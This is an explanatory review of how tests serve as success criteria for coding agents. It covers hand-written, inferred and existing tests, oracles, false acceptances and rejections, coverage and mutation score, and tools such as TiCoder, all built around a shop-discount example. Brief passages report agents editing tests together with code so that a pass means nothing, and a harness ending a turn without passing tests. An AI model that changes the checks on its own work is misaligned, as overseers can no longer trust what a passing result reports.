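# Hand-written, inferred and existing tests as success criteria for coding agents

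## What tests decide when an agent writes the code

A coding agent is a language model that edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results in a loop. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works until it treats the task as complete or something stops it. Few people want to read every intermediate version, so the person usually attaches a success criterion, a check that determines whether the work counts as done. The check is usually a set of tests, small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with the behaviour someone wants, so whoever supplies the tests decides what counts as success.

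Tests check only how an agent's code behaves, so the code doesn't have to resemble a model answer. Comparing the two directly would be simpler, but correct programs can look quite different from one another. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study of 177 correct patches (a patch is a set of edits to existing code). Of these, 45 differed in their text from the developers' own fix, and some changed other places in the program.

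### A test, its oracle and a discount

A test supplies an input, performs an action with it and checks the result against an expected one. The part that defines the correct result is called the oracle. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for "10% off orders over $100". One test could take a $200 order as its input, call the function that computes the amount due, and check that the result is $180, which is the oracle.

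A test's inputs and actions are usually easy to set up. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, locates the difficulty in the oracle, which judges whether the result is correct, because for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance and working them out by hand is laborious. In the paper's example, testing a leap-year function on 1900 requires knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. That knowledge may come from a written rule, the code's present behaviour, a person, or whatever the model retained from its training, and Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust the verdict. Their claim is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates for each kind of source.

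The discount request leaves two choices open. The first is whether an order of exactly $100 qualifies. Read strictly, "over" excludes it, but the owner may well have meant "from $100 up". The second is how to round half-cents. An order of $100.05 comes to $90.045 after the discount, which becomes $90.05 if the program rounds half up and $90.04 if it rounds half to even (to the neighbouring cent with an even last digit). Each choice has two options, so four different programs fit the request.

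| Program | Order of $200 | Order of $100 | Order of $100.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 excluded, half up | $180.00 | $100.00 | $90.05 |
| $100 excluded, half to even | $180.00 | $100.00 | $90.04 |
| $100 included, half up | $180.00 | $90.00 | $90.05 |
| $100 included, half to even | $180.00 | $90.00 | $90.04 |

The test that expects $180 for a $200 order passes all four.

### Guiding, gating and rewarding

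Tests guide the agent while it works. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent does some work, runs the check, reads the result and tries again until the check passes. A failure message such as "expected 180, got 200" gives the agent something concrete to act on. Anthropic warns that without a check it can run, the agent can only go by whether the work looks done, and the user has to notice every mistake.

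In *Red/green TDD*, the programmer Simon Willison recommends a routine from test-driven development (TDD), the practice of writing tests before code. The agent writes the tests, confirms that they fail (red), and then edits the code until they pass (green). An agent that skips the red step may end up with a test that already passed before the code changed, which is no evidence that the new code works.

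Tests are an imperfect guide for an agent, because it may keep working after they pass and the tests themselves may be wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that an incorrect expectation in an agent's own test can misdirect the repair. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Yang, Xue and colleagues replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. After its first passing test run, the model Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands on average. This continued work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent framework and 66% in another. In the cheaper framework, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80 to 87% of such runs.

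Stopping a run the first time a patch passes the agent's own tests is an imperfect remedy, because the patch can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues tried a rule that ends the run once the same patch has passed twice. It cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of solved tasks by one percentage point, but the sample did not rule out a loss larger than the two points they had set as tolerable. For one other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early helped because later edits broke more patches than they repaired.

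The same suite can also decide whether the agent's work is accepted. In Claude Code, a user can install a "Stop hook", a script that runs the tests and blocks the agent from ending its turn until they pass. After eight consecutive blocks, however, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn, so a finished turn doesn't prove that the tests passed. Benchmarks run the tests on the final patch and count the task as solved or unsolved, with no partial credit.

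In training, the test result becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that the field widely regards passing or failing a test suite as the most reliable reward for repository tasks, and pipelines can produce such suites in bulk. But errors spread further in training than when tests only decide whether to accept a code change, where a bad test leads to one bad decision. A bad test used as a reward alters the model, which learns from a wrong program that passed or unlearns something from a correct program that failed.

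### Where the tests come from

Hand-written tests are tests that a person writes for the task at hand, either in code or as precise scenarios with expected results. "An order of exactly $100 pays $100" counts as one even before anyone turns it into code. Inferred tests are tests that a model derives from a written request or from existing code. Existing tests are tests that someone wrote earlier for another purpose and that now serve as the criterion for the agent's task. If the shop moves its checkout to a new programming language, it can run the old checkout's tests against the new version. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, point out that this option exists for re-implementations, whereas genuinely new software starts with only a natural-language description.

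These categories can overlap. Thoughtworks' *TDD inside the agent loop* describes an arrangement in which the model drafts a failing test and a person checks that it tests the wanted behaviour before the agent writes any code. Such a test is inferred, but a person has approved its oracle. According to the same article, by far the most common arrangement at present is for the agent to write both tests and code without any human step. The finished test file may not show which arrangement produced it because, as Mughal and Bilal observe, an assertion that encodes a written specification can have the same syntax as one that encodes only the model's guess.

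Real projects mix these sources of tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (changes submitted for merging into a project) from five coding agents. The agents added or changed tests in 49.6% of the pull requests that touched code under test. In the rest, they relied on whatever tests the project already had.

Three measures make the sources comparable. Effort per task is the time a person spends getting a usable criterion for one task, whether by writing tests or by getting an old suite to run. Control is how far a person determines which behaviours the tests check and what the right answers are. An owner settles the boundary by writing the $100 scenario. If a model infers the tests instead, the boundary is left to the model, perhaps without the owner noticing that there was one. Review burden is the work that remains for people in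 reading and judging tests, code or failures. It never falls to zero, because code that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to a team.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A finite test suite checks only some of the situations in which a program has to work. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish a plausible patch, which passes a given suite, from a correct one, which meets the requirement in every situation where the program is supposed to work.

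A false acceptance occurs when a wrong program passes the tests. If the owner meant strictly more than $100, a program that discounts the $100 order is wrong, but it still passes the $200 test. A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails. If the owner has no preference about half-cents, a test that requires $90.05 for the $100.05 order fails two correct programs. The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided here because the literature uses it in opposite senses. The Qwen Team uses it for an incorrect solution that passes, while *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses it for a test that fails when it should have passed.

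A single test can accept a wrong patch and reject a correct one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had models write tests for 619 repository tasks and ran the suites against a pool of 82,579 patches from coding agents. One task concerned Caddy, a web server that refused to start when a user listed several default network addresses. A test by the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the faulty version and passed on the developers' fix, as it should. But it did not check the order of the addresses, which the benchmark's official tests do check, so it passed a patch that those tests fail. It also required an error for an empty address list, which neither the bug report nor the official tests require, so it failed a patch that the official tests pass. The study counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, but the bug report does not mention address order, so it is debatable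 whether the test was wrong to accept the first patch.

Stricter tests do not solve the problem, because they can also reject correct patches. Over all 619 tasks, that model's suites rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches, more than any other model's, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. These suites would score highly on a measure that counted only the bugs caught.

A regression test checks that behaviour which worked before still works. For example, a $50 order that cost $50 before the discount existed should still cost $50 afterwards. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use both "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and must pass on the new, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which must pass on both. The $200 test is fail-to-pass, and the $50 test is pass-to-pass. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the two results separately, since a patch can fix the reported fault and break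 something else.

Held-out tests are used to judge the agent's code, and the agent cannot see them while it works. Suppose the agent sees only the $200 test and writes a program that charges $180 for every order. The program passes that test but fails a held-out test with a $300 order and an expected total of $270. The agent must see neither the held-out test nor its result until it has settled on a final patch. Wu and colleagues caution that even then, a hidden test is not necessarily independent. If the same model wrote both the patch and the hidden test, both can contain the same misreading of the request, and a developer's test from a public project may already have been in the model's training data.

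### Coverage and mutation score

Two numbers commonly stand in for the quality of a suite. Both are easy to follow on one of the four discount programs:

```
def amount_due(total):
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return round_half_up(total)
```

Line coverage is the share of code lines that the tests run. The $50 test runs two of the three lines in the function's body, so its coverage is 67%; the $200 test runs all three and reaches 100%. Coverage doesn't measure whether a test would catch a wrong result, so a test that ran the same lines with no oracle would score the same.

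Mutation score addresses that gap. A tool inserts small bugs into the code, one at a time, and runs the tests against each altered version, called a mutant. The score is the number of bugs detected divided by the number of valid bugs inserted. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, write it as

MS = |K| / |V|

where V is the set of inserted edits that compiled and K the set of those on which some test fails, hangs or crashes. Their edits include reversing a comparison and changing a number to zero or to the next number up. Take four mutants of the discount function: ">" becomes "<", ">" becomes ">=", 100 becomes 101, and 0.9 becomes 0. The $200 test detects the reversed comparison (the customer pays $200) and the zero (the customer pays nothing). It misses the other two, so a suite with full line coverage has a mutation score of 50%.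 Adding an order of $100 that should cost $100, and one of $100.50 that should cost $90.45, brings the score to 100%.

Papers differ slightly in what they count as a valid bug. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) also leaves out equivalent mutants, which are edits that change a program's text but not its behaviour. If the shop counted in whole cents, changing "more than 10,000" to "at least 10,001" would be such an edit, and no test could tell the two versions apart. Egashira and colleagues have an agent break one stated requirement at a time instead of using mechanical edits.

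In a small experiment at Thoughtworks, agents wrote a program that turns raw records into a report, together with its tests. In every solution with a measured mutation score, coverage was 99 or 100%, but the mutation scores ranged from 77 to 90%.

Neither coverage nor mutation score measures whether the code does what the person wanted. The mutant with ">=" counts as a bug only because the current program uses ">", although both versions fit the owner's request. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, tested how much this dependence on the existing code matters, using over 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for Java methods with known real bugs. When the models were given correct code and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, some coverage measures and the mutation score were useful for comparing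 different models' suites. Coverage was no longer reliable when the code might already contain the bug. Mutation score couldn't be used at all in that case, because it requires tests that pass on the current code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

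## Writing the tests by hand

With hand-written tests, a person decides what the code has to do before the agent writes any of it. Thoughtworks notes that if the person writes scenarios in ordinary language, the agent may first have to turn them into code.

### From a request to failing tests

The shop owner's request for "10% off orders over $100" is small enough to show the whole procedure. The first step is to list the behaviours the owner wants: large orders get the discount and small orders cost the same as before. The list should also include the questions the request leaves open, which are whether an order of exactly $100 gets the discount and how to handle half-cents. Most of the thinking happens at this step. Thoughtworks observes that writing a test first makes a person work out how the code will behave in use before anyone builds it, whereas an agent can produce a test at the same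 time as its plan for the code.

For each open question, the author then looks for an input, here an order, on which the rival programs charge different amounts. Only an order of exactly $100.00 settles the boundary question, because $99.99 and $100.01 cost the same under both readings. The rounding question needs an order whose discounted price ends in half a cent, but not every such order works. An order of $100.15 comes to $90.135, which both rules round to $90.14 because the upper neighbour is also the even one. An order of $100.05 works because it comes to $90.045, which one rule rounds to $90.05 and the other to $90.04. One in twenty of the possible totals above $100 separates the two rules.

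The author then writes down the expected results. They have to come from the owner's decision, because copying them from a program's output would only record what that program happens to do. Suppose the owner decides that an order of exactly $100 pays full price and that half-cents round up:

| Case | Order total | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| Large order | $200.00 | $180.00 |
| Small order, unchanged | $50.00 | $50.00 |
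| Exactly at the threshold | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Discount ends in half a cent | $100.05 | $90.05 |

The threshold test removes the two programs that give the $100 order a discount, and the half-cent test removes one of the remaining two, leaving one. In general, *k* independent yes-or-no choices allow 2^*k* different programs, but *k* tests can be enough to pick one, so ten tests could settle a request with 1,024 possible interpretations. This works only if each test targets a choice. Tests at $300, $400 and $500 would not rule out any of the four discount programs.

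Before handing over the tests, the author runs them on the current code, which still charges everyone full price. The $200 and $100.05 tests fail, as they should. The $50 and $100 tests are regression tests and already pass, which leaves a small gap because nobody has seen them fail. ACCU's *UI Development with BDD and Approval Testing* advises, "Never trust a test that you haven't seen fail." For the $100 test, the author can write a throwaway version of the discount that uses ">=" and confirm that the test rejects it, which is mutation testing done by hand.

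A failing test is evidence only if someone checks why it failed. A test that calls a misspelled function, for example, would fail on any program, including a correct one. Thoughtworks makes the same point about agents that run this step alone.

Finally, the agent gets the tests as files that it may run but not change. *AI Coding Tests* (2025), a course module, advises developers to lock in failing tests before asking an agent to code. Vaccari, a developer at Thoughtworks, explains why in his talk *A Harness for Behaviour* (2026): agents sometimes change the tests and the code together, and then nobody can be sure what a pass means. He keeps his tests in data files separate from the program, partly so that he can easily notice when an agent has edited one.

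### Examples, properties and approved scenarios

The four rows above are example tests, each with one input and one answer. They are quick to write and easy to check, but they cover only the orders they list.

A property-based test states a rule instead, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For Python, *AI Coding Tests* recommends the tool Hypothesis as a way to catch code that is almost right. One simple rule for the shop is that nobody ever pays more than the order total. The rounding decision can also become a rule. Let *t* be the order total and *d* the amount due, both in whole cents. Then for every order above $100:

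−5 < 10*d* − 9*t* ≤ 5

For the $100.05 order, 9*t* is 90,045. Charging 9,005 cents gives a difference of 5, which the rule allows, and charging 9,004 gives −5, which it forbids. Exactly one amount satisfies the rule for each order, so the rule is as strict as a full list of right answers. It also contains no rounding function, so a mistake in the program's rounding is unlikely to reappear in the test.

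Generated inputs find some errors much more reliably than others. Suppose a tool draws 100 totals at random between one cent and $1,000. Of the 100,000 possible totals, 4,500 give different results under the two rounding rules, so the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 99%. Only one total exposes the boundary error, and the chance of drawing it is about one in a thousand. Real tools don't draw evenly and often favour special values, but an author who already knows where the boundary lies has no reason to rely on chance, so the $100 example should stay in the suite beside the rule.

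Rules are also easier to get wrong than examples, because each one makes a claim about every input. The plausible rule "A larger order never costs less than a smaller one" is false for all four discount programs, since an order of $99.99 costs $99.99 and an order of $110 costs $99. As a success criterion, this rule would reject every correct program. The owner could at least learn from it that a customer with $99.99 in the basket can save money by adding a $5 item.

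The third form is the plain-language scenario, which a person without programming experience can read and approve. Thoughtworks describes a version called Approved Scenarios, which the programmer Ivett Ördög advocates. Each application gets its own test runner, which displays the scenarios in a form that suits the subject. The person checks a scenario thoroughly, then freezes its expected result. If a later code change produces a different result, the person has to approve the scenario again.

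Vaccari, who credits Ördög with the idea, has the agent build the runner and draft the table of scenarios, then checks and extends the table himself. In his example, the draft covers a greeting with a name and one without. He adds a request with an empty name, which should produce "Hello, stranger!". The model's draft is a convenience, and the person's control depends on how critically they read it.

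The online catalogue Augmented Coding Patterns lists a closely related technique, *Approved Fixtures*, among Ördög's contributions. Each test is a file that holds an input and its expected output in whatever notation is easiest to check by eye. For the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules, the file contains two small drawings made of dots and hash signs, one for each generation. Vaccari similarly types out a map for a board game, showing the units and the woods that block their line of sight.

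This approach makes reviewing less work, because a person validates the runner once and then reads only one short file for each new case. The runner also rewrites the files with the program's actual results, so any change in behaviour appears as a difference between the old file and the new one. Augmented Coding Patterns describes a companion pattern, Constrained Tests, which uses a test format whose parser rejects any case without enough checks. This rules out tests that run the code but verify nothing.

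Not everything has a notation like this. Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks writes in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) that some of her colleagues get good results with approved fixtures, but that the pattern is easier to apply in some areas than in others and they use it selectively. It works well for a price table or a board position. For the shop, the four-row table would cover most of what the tests need to check, and whoever maintains the code could add the rounding rule with little effort.

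### A library that consists of tests

In January 2026 the developer Drew Breunig took this division of labour to its limit by publishing a library that contains no code. The library, whenwords, is for converting between timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". It consists of a specification of about 500 lines, a file with 125 test cases, and installation instructions (Breunig, 2026, *All You Need is Specs?*). Each test case pairs an input with an expected output in YAML, a plain-text data format that isn't tied to any one programming language.

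The user installs the library by pasting a short prompt into a coding agent and filling in the language and location. The prompt tells the agent to read the specification, turn the test cases into a test file for that language, write the five functions and keep running the tests until they all pass. Breunig tried this in Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and also got a version in Excel formulas. He says that with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the first attempt worked in every language he tried.

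Sharing tests across languages predates coding agents. Willison (2026), who wrote about whenwords, had noted in 2010 that Twitter was publishing YAML tests for its tweet-parsing rules so that people could reimplement the rules in other languages. People had to write each of those implementations themselves. With whenwords, the author writes the tests once, averaging 25 cases per function, and every later user gets an implementation by prompting an agent.

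Breunig himself calls the project silly and lists five reasons to prefer libraries with code. His tests check outputs but not speed, which matters little for a date formatter but a great deal for a web browser. Bugs are hard to reproduce when every customer has a different generated program. A correction to the specification that helps the Elixir version might harm another, so he would have to rebuild and test the library for every combination of agent and language, or 80 combinations with the four agents and twenty languages he imagines. He also compares his 125 tests with the 51,445 of SQLite, a widely used database, and says he would not build on a database that came only as a specification. His other reasons are the steady updates and the community that come with shared code.

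### Measured effort and benefit

The best-known measurements of test-first work are from a time when people also wrote the code. In 2008 Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft and colleagues published a study of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had adopted test-driven development. InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009) reports that the four teams' products had 40 to 90% fewer defects per line of code before release than similar projects that did not use the method. The teams estimated that the method had added 15 to 35% to their initial development time. Some of that time went into writing test code. The Windows team wrote 66 lines of it for every 100 lines of product code, and the MSN team wrote 89.

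These comparisons were between different products and teams, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. The results of controlled experiments are less favorable. In *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, Santos, Vegas and colleagues ran 12 experiments with 411 participants at four companies and eight universities. The participants, who were new to test-driven development, solved programming tasks both with that method and with one that had equally short cycles but put the tests after the code. The researchers measured quality with their own set of tests. The programs were slightly better when the tests came last, although the difference was not statistically significant.

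Santos and colleagues suspect that the choice of comparison explains the conflict with earlier studies. Many industrial case studies compared test-driven development with the waterfall model, in which developers write all the code before testing it. The benefit may therefore come from working in short cycles, which the waterfall model lacks. They also acknowledge that experienced practitioners might do better than the novices they studied, and that their experiments may have been too short to show a gain.

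Neither study is strong evidence about coding agents, because the same people wrote both the tests and the code, and the main thing that varied was which they wrote first. When an agent writes the code, a test written beforehand also communicates a person's decision to the agent. The industrial figure of 15 to 35% extra time could also greatly understate the share of human effort that goes into tests. Suppose a feature takes ten hours without test-first work and twelve with it, an increase of 20%. If an agent takes over nearly all the coding, the hours spent on tests remain and may become most of the person's work.

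There is some direct evidence that tests help a model write correct code. *Code Generation and Testing in the Era of AI-Native Software Engineering*, a University of Waterloo thesis, added tests to the problem descriptions it gave GPT-4 and Llama 3. On MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short programming exercises, the models consistently solved more problems than they did from the description alone. Those models are several generations behind today's, and writing a single function is a much smaller job than changing a large project. Part of the gain may also have come from the tests serving as examples, which can clarify a vague description even if nobody runs them.

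Breunig's experience is more recent, but he doesn't report trying to build whenwords from the specification alone, so his success can't show how much the 125 tests contributed.

### Mistakes that a person can build in

A person writing tests by hand can miss a case, even in a table that looks complete. One of Vaccari's slides illustrates the rule that premium customers get free shipping for large orders, except for oversized items. The table's five rows include a premium customer with a small order and two premium customers with oversized items, but no premium customer with a large order of ordinary goods, the only case in which the rule grants free shipping. A program that charged that customer $50 would pass all five tests.

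The expected results can be wrong as well. Another slide says that if an order takes the inventory below a safe level, the shop should back-order enough to bring it to twice that level. With a safe level of 10, an order that leaves 9 items in stock calls for a back-order of 11, to reach 20. The table lists a back-order of 20. Five of its ten rows contradict the stated rule, but all ten fit a second rule, under which the shop always back-orders twice the safe level, however much is left. An agent that had to pass this table would implement the second rule. These slides are only illustrations from a talk, and perhaps the stated rule is wrong rather than the table. Anyone who does the subtraction can find the conflict, which would be harder to spot in a page of test code.

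A third mistake is to test how the program works when only the outcome matters. Vaccari's example is a shop that needs to place back-orders at checkout for products that are running low. An agent's test checked that the program called `checkInventory` for each item in the cart. A program that looked up all the items at once would fail this test even if it placed the right back-orders, which would be a false rejection. Vaccari blames agents for such tests, but people write them too, especially when they already have a solution in mind. His remedy is black-box testing, in which tests use only the program's inputs and outputs.

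It isn't always obvious which of a program's actions count as external behavior. The checkout example in *Approved Fixtures* records three calls to other services, which reserve the stock, calculate the price and take the payment. A program that calculated the price before reserving the stock would produce a different file and fail the test, although the customer would still pay $1,000. The calls belong in the test if their order matters to the business. Otherwise, the test rejects a good program. Only someone who knows the business can tell whether the order matters.

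This is also why hand-written tests give a person more control than tests from any other source. Someone chose each input and each answer, and can say why. But that control covers only the questions the person thought to ask. Suppose the shop also sells gift cards, and nobody has considered whether a gift card counts towards the $100. There are then eight possible programs instead of four, and the tests that seemed to leave one program actually leave two. The agent will pick one of them, and the tests will pass either way. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* makes the same point about automated checks in general, which cannot establish correctness if the person never clearly specified what they wanted.

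Each new task needs its own tests, and some old tests need revising when a requirement changes. If the shop raises its threshold to $150, the test that expects $90.05 for a $100.05 order will reject every correct program, so somebody will notice it. The test at exactly $100 will still pass, but it will no longer test the boundary, and a program that wrongly discounts an order of exactly $150 will pass until someone adds a test for that amount.

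## Inferring the tests from a written request

When nobody writes tests for a task, the model can derive them from the request, which may be one sentence in a chat, a bug report or a long specification. This takes the person almost no effort before the work starts, but the model must then answer every question the shop owner answered by filling in the four-row table.

### From a request to candidate tests

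For the request "10% off orders over $100", the model reads the request and the existing code and, like a human author, lists the behaviours the owner seems to want. The list may omit what happens to an order of exactly $100 or how half-cents are rounded. The model then writes a candidate test for each listed behaviour and runs it on the unchanged code.

| Candidate test | Unchanged code charges | Result |
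|---|---|---|
| $200 order costs $180 | $200 | Fails |
| $100 order costs $90 | $100 | Fails |
| $100 order costs $100 | $100 | Passes |
| $100.05 order costs $90.05 | $100.05 | Fails |
| $100.05 order costs $90.04 | $100.05 | Fails |

The model then keeps the tests that fail for the stated reason, which here is that the discount doesn't exist yet. Finally, the agent edits the code until all of those tests pass.

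Running the tests on the old code shows which behaviours are missing, but not which ones the owner wanted. Suppose the model reads "over $100" as "from $100 up". Its test for a $100 order requires a total of $90 and fails, because the old code has no discount. Under the strict reading, the test requires $100 and already passes. A procedure that keeps only failing tests would keep the first test and discard the second, so it favours readings that change the program's behaviour. It doesn't help with the half-cents either, because both of the rival tests fail.

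The agent now writes a program with ">=", every test passes, and the shop gives away $10 on each $100 order. The model made a decision that the owner made in the hand-written version, and nobody told the owner there was a choice. The owner can reverse it only by reading the test file and recognising that the $100 line, unlike the $200 line, goes beyond the request.

Tests inferred from a request may not check how a gap in that request was filled. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 small programming tasks, each with one deliberate gap in the request, such as whether a sequence counts from zero or from one. Each task had two reference programs that differed only in how they filled the gap. Three models each wrote five test suites per task, 600 in all, and 42.7% of the suites had no test that one reference program passed and the other failed. The share ranged from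 31.0% to 49.5% across models. Each of the remaining suites had at least one test that accepted only one way of filling the gap, though no person had chosen that way.

Asking a model to look for the gap afterwards worked poorly. It found the gap in only 4 of 30 reviews when it reviewed the request, tests and code together. When it reviewed the requirement itself, it found the gap all 30 times, but the reviews listed a median of seven points each. Only 17.3% of all the points concerned the gap, so someone would have to read through the rest to find it. Mitsui, an independent researcher, planted the gaps on purpose, so the rates for everyday requests could be quite different.

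### Asking only where programs disagree

A person can make such decisions themselves without writing any tests. The model writes several candidate programs and several candidate tests. A tool then runs every test on every program and shows the person only the tests that some programs pass and others fail. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that works this way. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) developed it further and tried it with programmers.

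TiCoder ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the candidate programs. If *P* programs pass a test and *F* programs fail it, the test's score is

s = min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*)

An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. If the candidates are the four discount programs, the $200 test scores 0, so the owner never sees it. The $100 test and the half-cent test score 1. The owner might first see the question "Should an order of $100 cost $100?" and then "Should an order of $100.05 cost $90.05?" The owner can answer yes, no or undefined, and the tool discards every program that contradicts a yes or a no. After two answers, one program is left, and the tool keeps the approved tests as a small suite.

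An even split is useful because either answer removes about half of the programs. But the score leaves out programs that crash on the test, so a high-scoring test can waste a question. One task in the study involved counting zeros in a list, and its top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 different candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The reference solution crashed too, so the right answer was "undefined", which eliminates no programs.

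In the user study, 15 participants each completed three short Python tasks. For each task, they saw suggestions written by GPT-3.5 and had to say which one was correct, if any. Each set of suggestions contained one correct program and four faulty ones. Participants used a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed all five programs without asking anything. Another first asked whether each of two tests should pass, then removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed only the input of each test and asked the participant for the output.

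| Measure (mean) | No questions | Judge two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant, but the rise to 0.64 was not. Both kinds of question significantly lowered the reported load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

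People judged a proposed answer more reliably than they produced one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. That mistake makes the tool throw out every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might not have caught the error if the tool had proposed 3, so the owner could also approve a wrong answer because saying yes is easy.

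The study had only fifteen participants, and its conditions were favourable. The researchers chose tests that would each rule out one or two of the five programs, so some of the benefit may come from having fewer programs to read. The tasks also specified what the program should do, so participants only had to recognise a given intention in a test, which is easier than working out their own. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine of them as working in academia.

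Fakhoury and colleagues also tested the method on MBPP and HumanEval, using a reference solution in place of the user. On MBPP, GPT-4-32k's first-choice program was correct 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after one yes-or-no question and 83.7% after five. Including all of MBPP's own tests in the prompt resulted in 80.9%, about the same as asking one question. The simulated user never makes a mistake, so the researchers treat these gains as an upper bound for real users.

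### When every candidate makes the same choice

TiCoder can ask about the boundary only if some of the candidate programs treat it differently. If the model writes 100 programs and all of them use ">=", the $100 test scores 0 and TiCoder doesn't ask about it. Mitsui cites work by Richter and Papadakis which found that a model often repeats one interpretation of an unclear request instead of varying it. The model repeated a wrong interpretation in 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10 to 16% of MBPP tasks, and 18 to 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems.

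Using several models should help, though it costs more. Mitsui also cites Orchid, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous functions, in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs and two from different models on 57%. Lahiri warns that sampling many implementations becomes expensive for large pieces of code. A hundred versions of a discount function cost little, but few people would pay for that many versions of an hour-long agent task just to find a question to ask.

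Mitsui's own method deliberately creates the disagreement. A model names each point the request leaves open, then writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only on that point. The tool keeps an input only if the two programs give different results on it. The person sees both results and picks one. The point's name, the input and the chosen result form a record that Mitsui calls a decision pin, which serves as both an instruction to the agent and a test of its code. For the shop, the pin would hold the name "order of exactly $100", the input $100.00 and the chosen result, $100.

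With each of two models, the method found an input that separated the two reference programs for 92.5% of the 40 planted gaps. The finished pin captured the intended decision for 85% of the gaps with one model and 90% with the other. When pins were used as tests on 703 separately written programs, their verdicts agreed with the benchmark's in 96 to 97% of cases. As instructions, they worked no better than a sentence that stated the same rule with the same scope, which suggests that pins are mainly useful for finding the question and checking the answer. The method depends on the model to list the right points, so a gap the model doesn't list gets no pin.

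*CONTRA* (2026) also starts from questions. The model searches the request for open questions until two rounds in a row add nothing new, or until it reaches a limit. For each question, it then writes two completions of the request that differ only in how they answer it. A question is worth a person's time if the answer changes how the program behaves, so a question such as what to name a variable would drop out.

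Even a good question can be tedious if it concerns only one input. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions about whole classes of inputs. In its example, a table has several rows for the same user, and the choices are one output row per user or one per user and date. The tool looks for a class of inputs on which as many candidate programs as possible differ, then groups the programs so that any answer eliminates a large share of them. For the shop, the question would be "What happens to an order exactly at the threshold?" Unlike a test at $100, the answer would still hold if the threshold rose to $150. But a person or tool still has to turn the answer into tests before it can be used to check whether the agent's work is done.

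Alternatively, the model can ask questions in conversation. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) measures how well models do this on 419 contest problems from which people deleted information, leaving about 690 ambiguous points. According to Mitsui's summary, models that write better code don't necessarily ask better questions, and performance falls sharply as the number of gaps in a request grows.

### Rules instead of examples

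Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into something a machine can check. Tests are the simplest form. A postcondition, a rule that every output must satisfy, covers more inputs. The more formal options are specifications that a program verifier can prove for all inputs, and specialised languages from which a tool can generate the program.

His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". This could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that occurs more than once. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the first reading gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second gives 1, 3, 4. One test on this list distinguishes the two readings, and a postcondition such as "the result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input" does so for every list with a duplicate.

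Models can write useful rules of this kind. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. Some of the bugs they caught had been missed by an older automatic tool. The remaining problem is knowing whether a rule matches what the user meant, which only the user can confirm.

Measuring a rule's soundness and completeness helps narrow down what the user has to check. A rule is sound if it accepts every known correct pair of input and output, so an unsound rule causes false rejections. Completeness is the share of deliberately corrupted outputs that the rule rejects, so a rule with low completeness causes false acceptances. The rule that no customer pays more than the order total is sound for the shop but far from complete, because it still accepts the result if a tool changes the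 correct $90.05 to $90.04.

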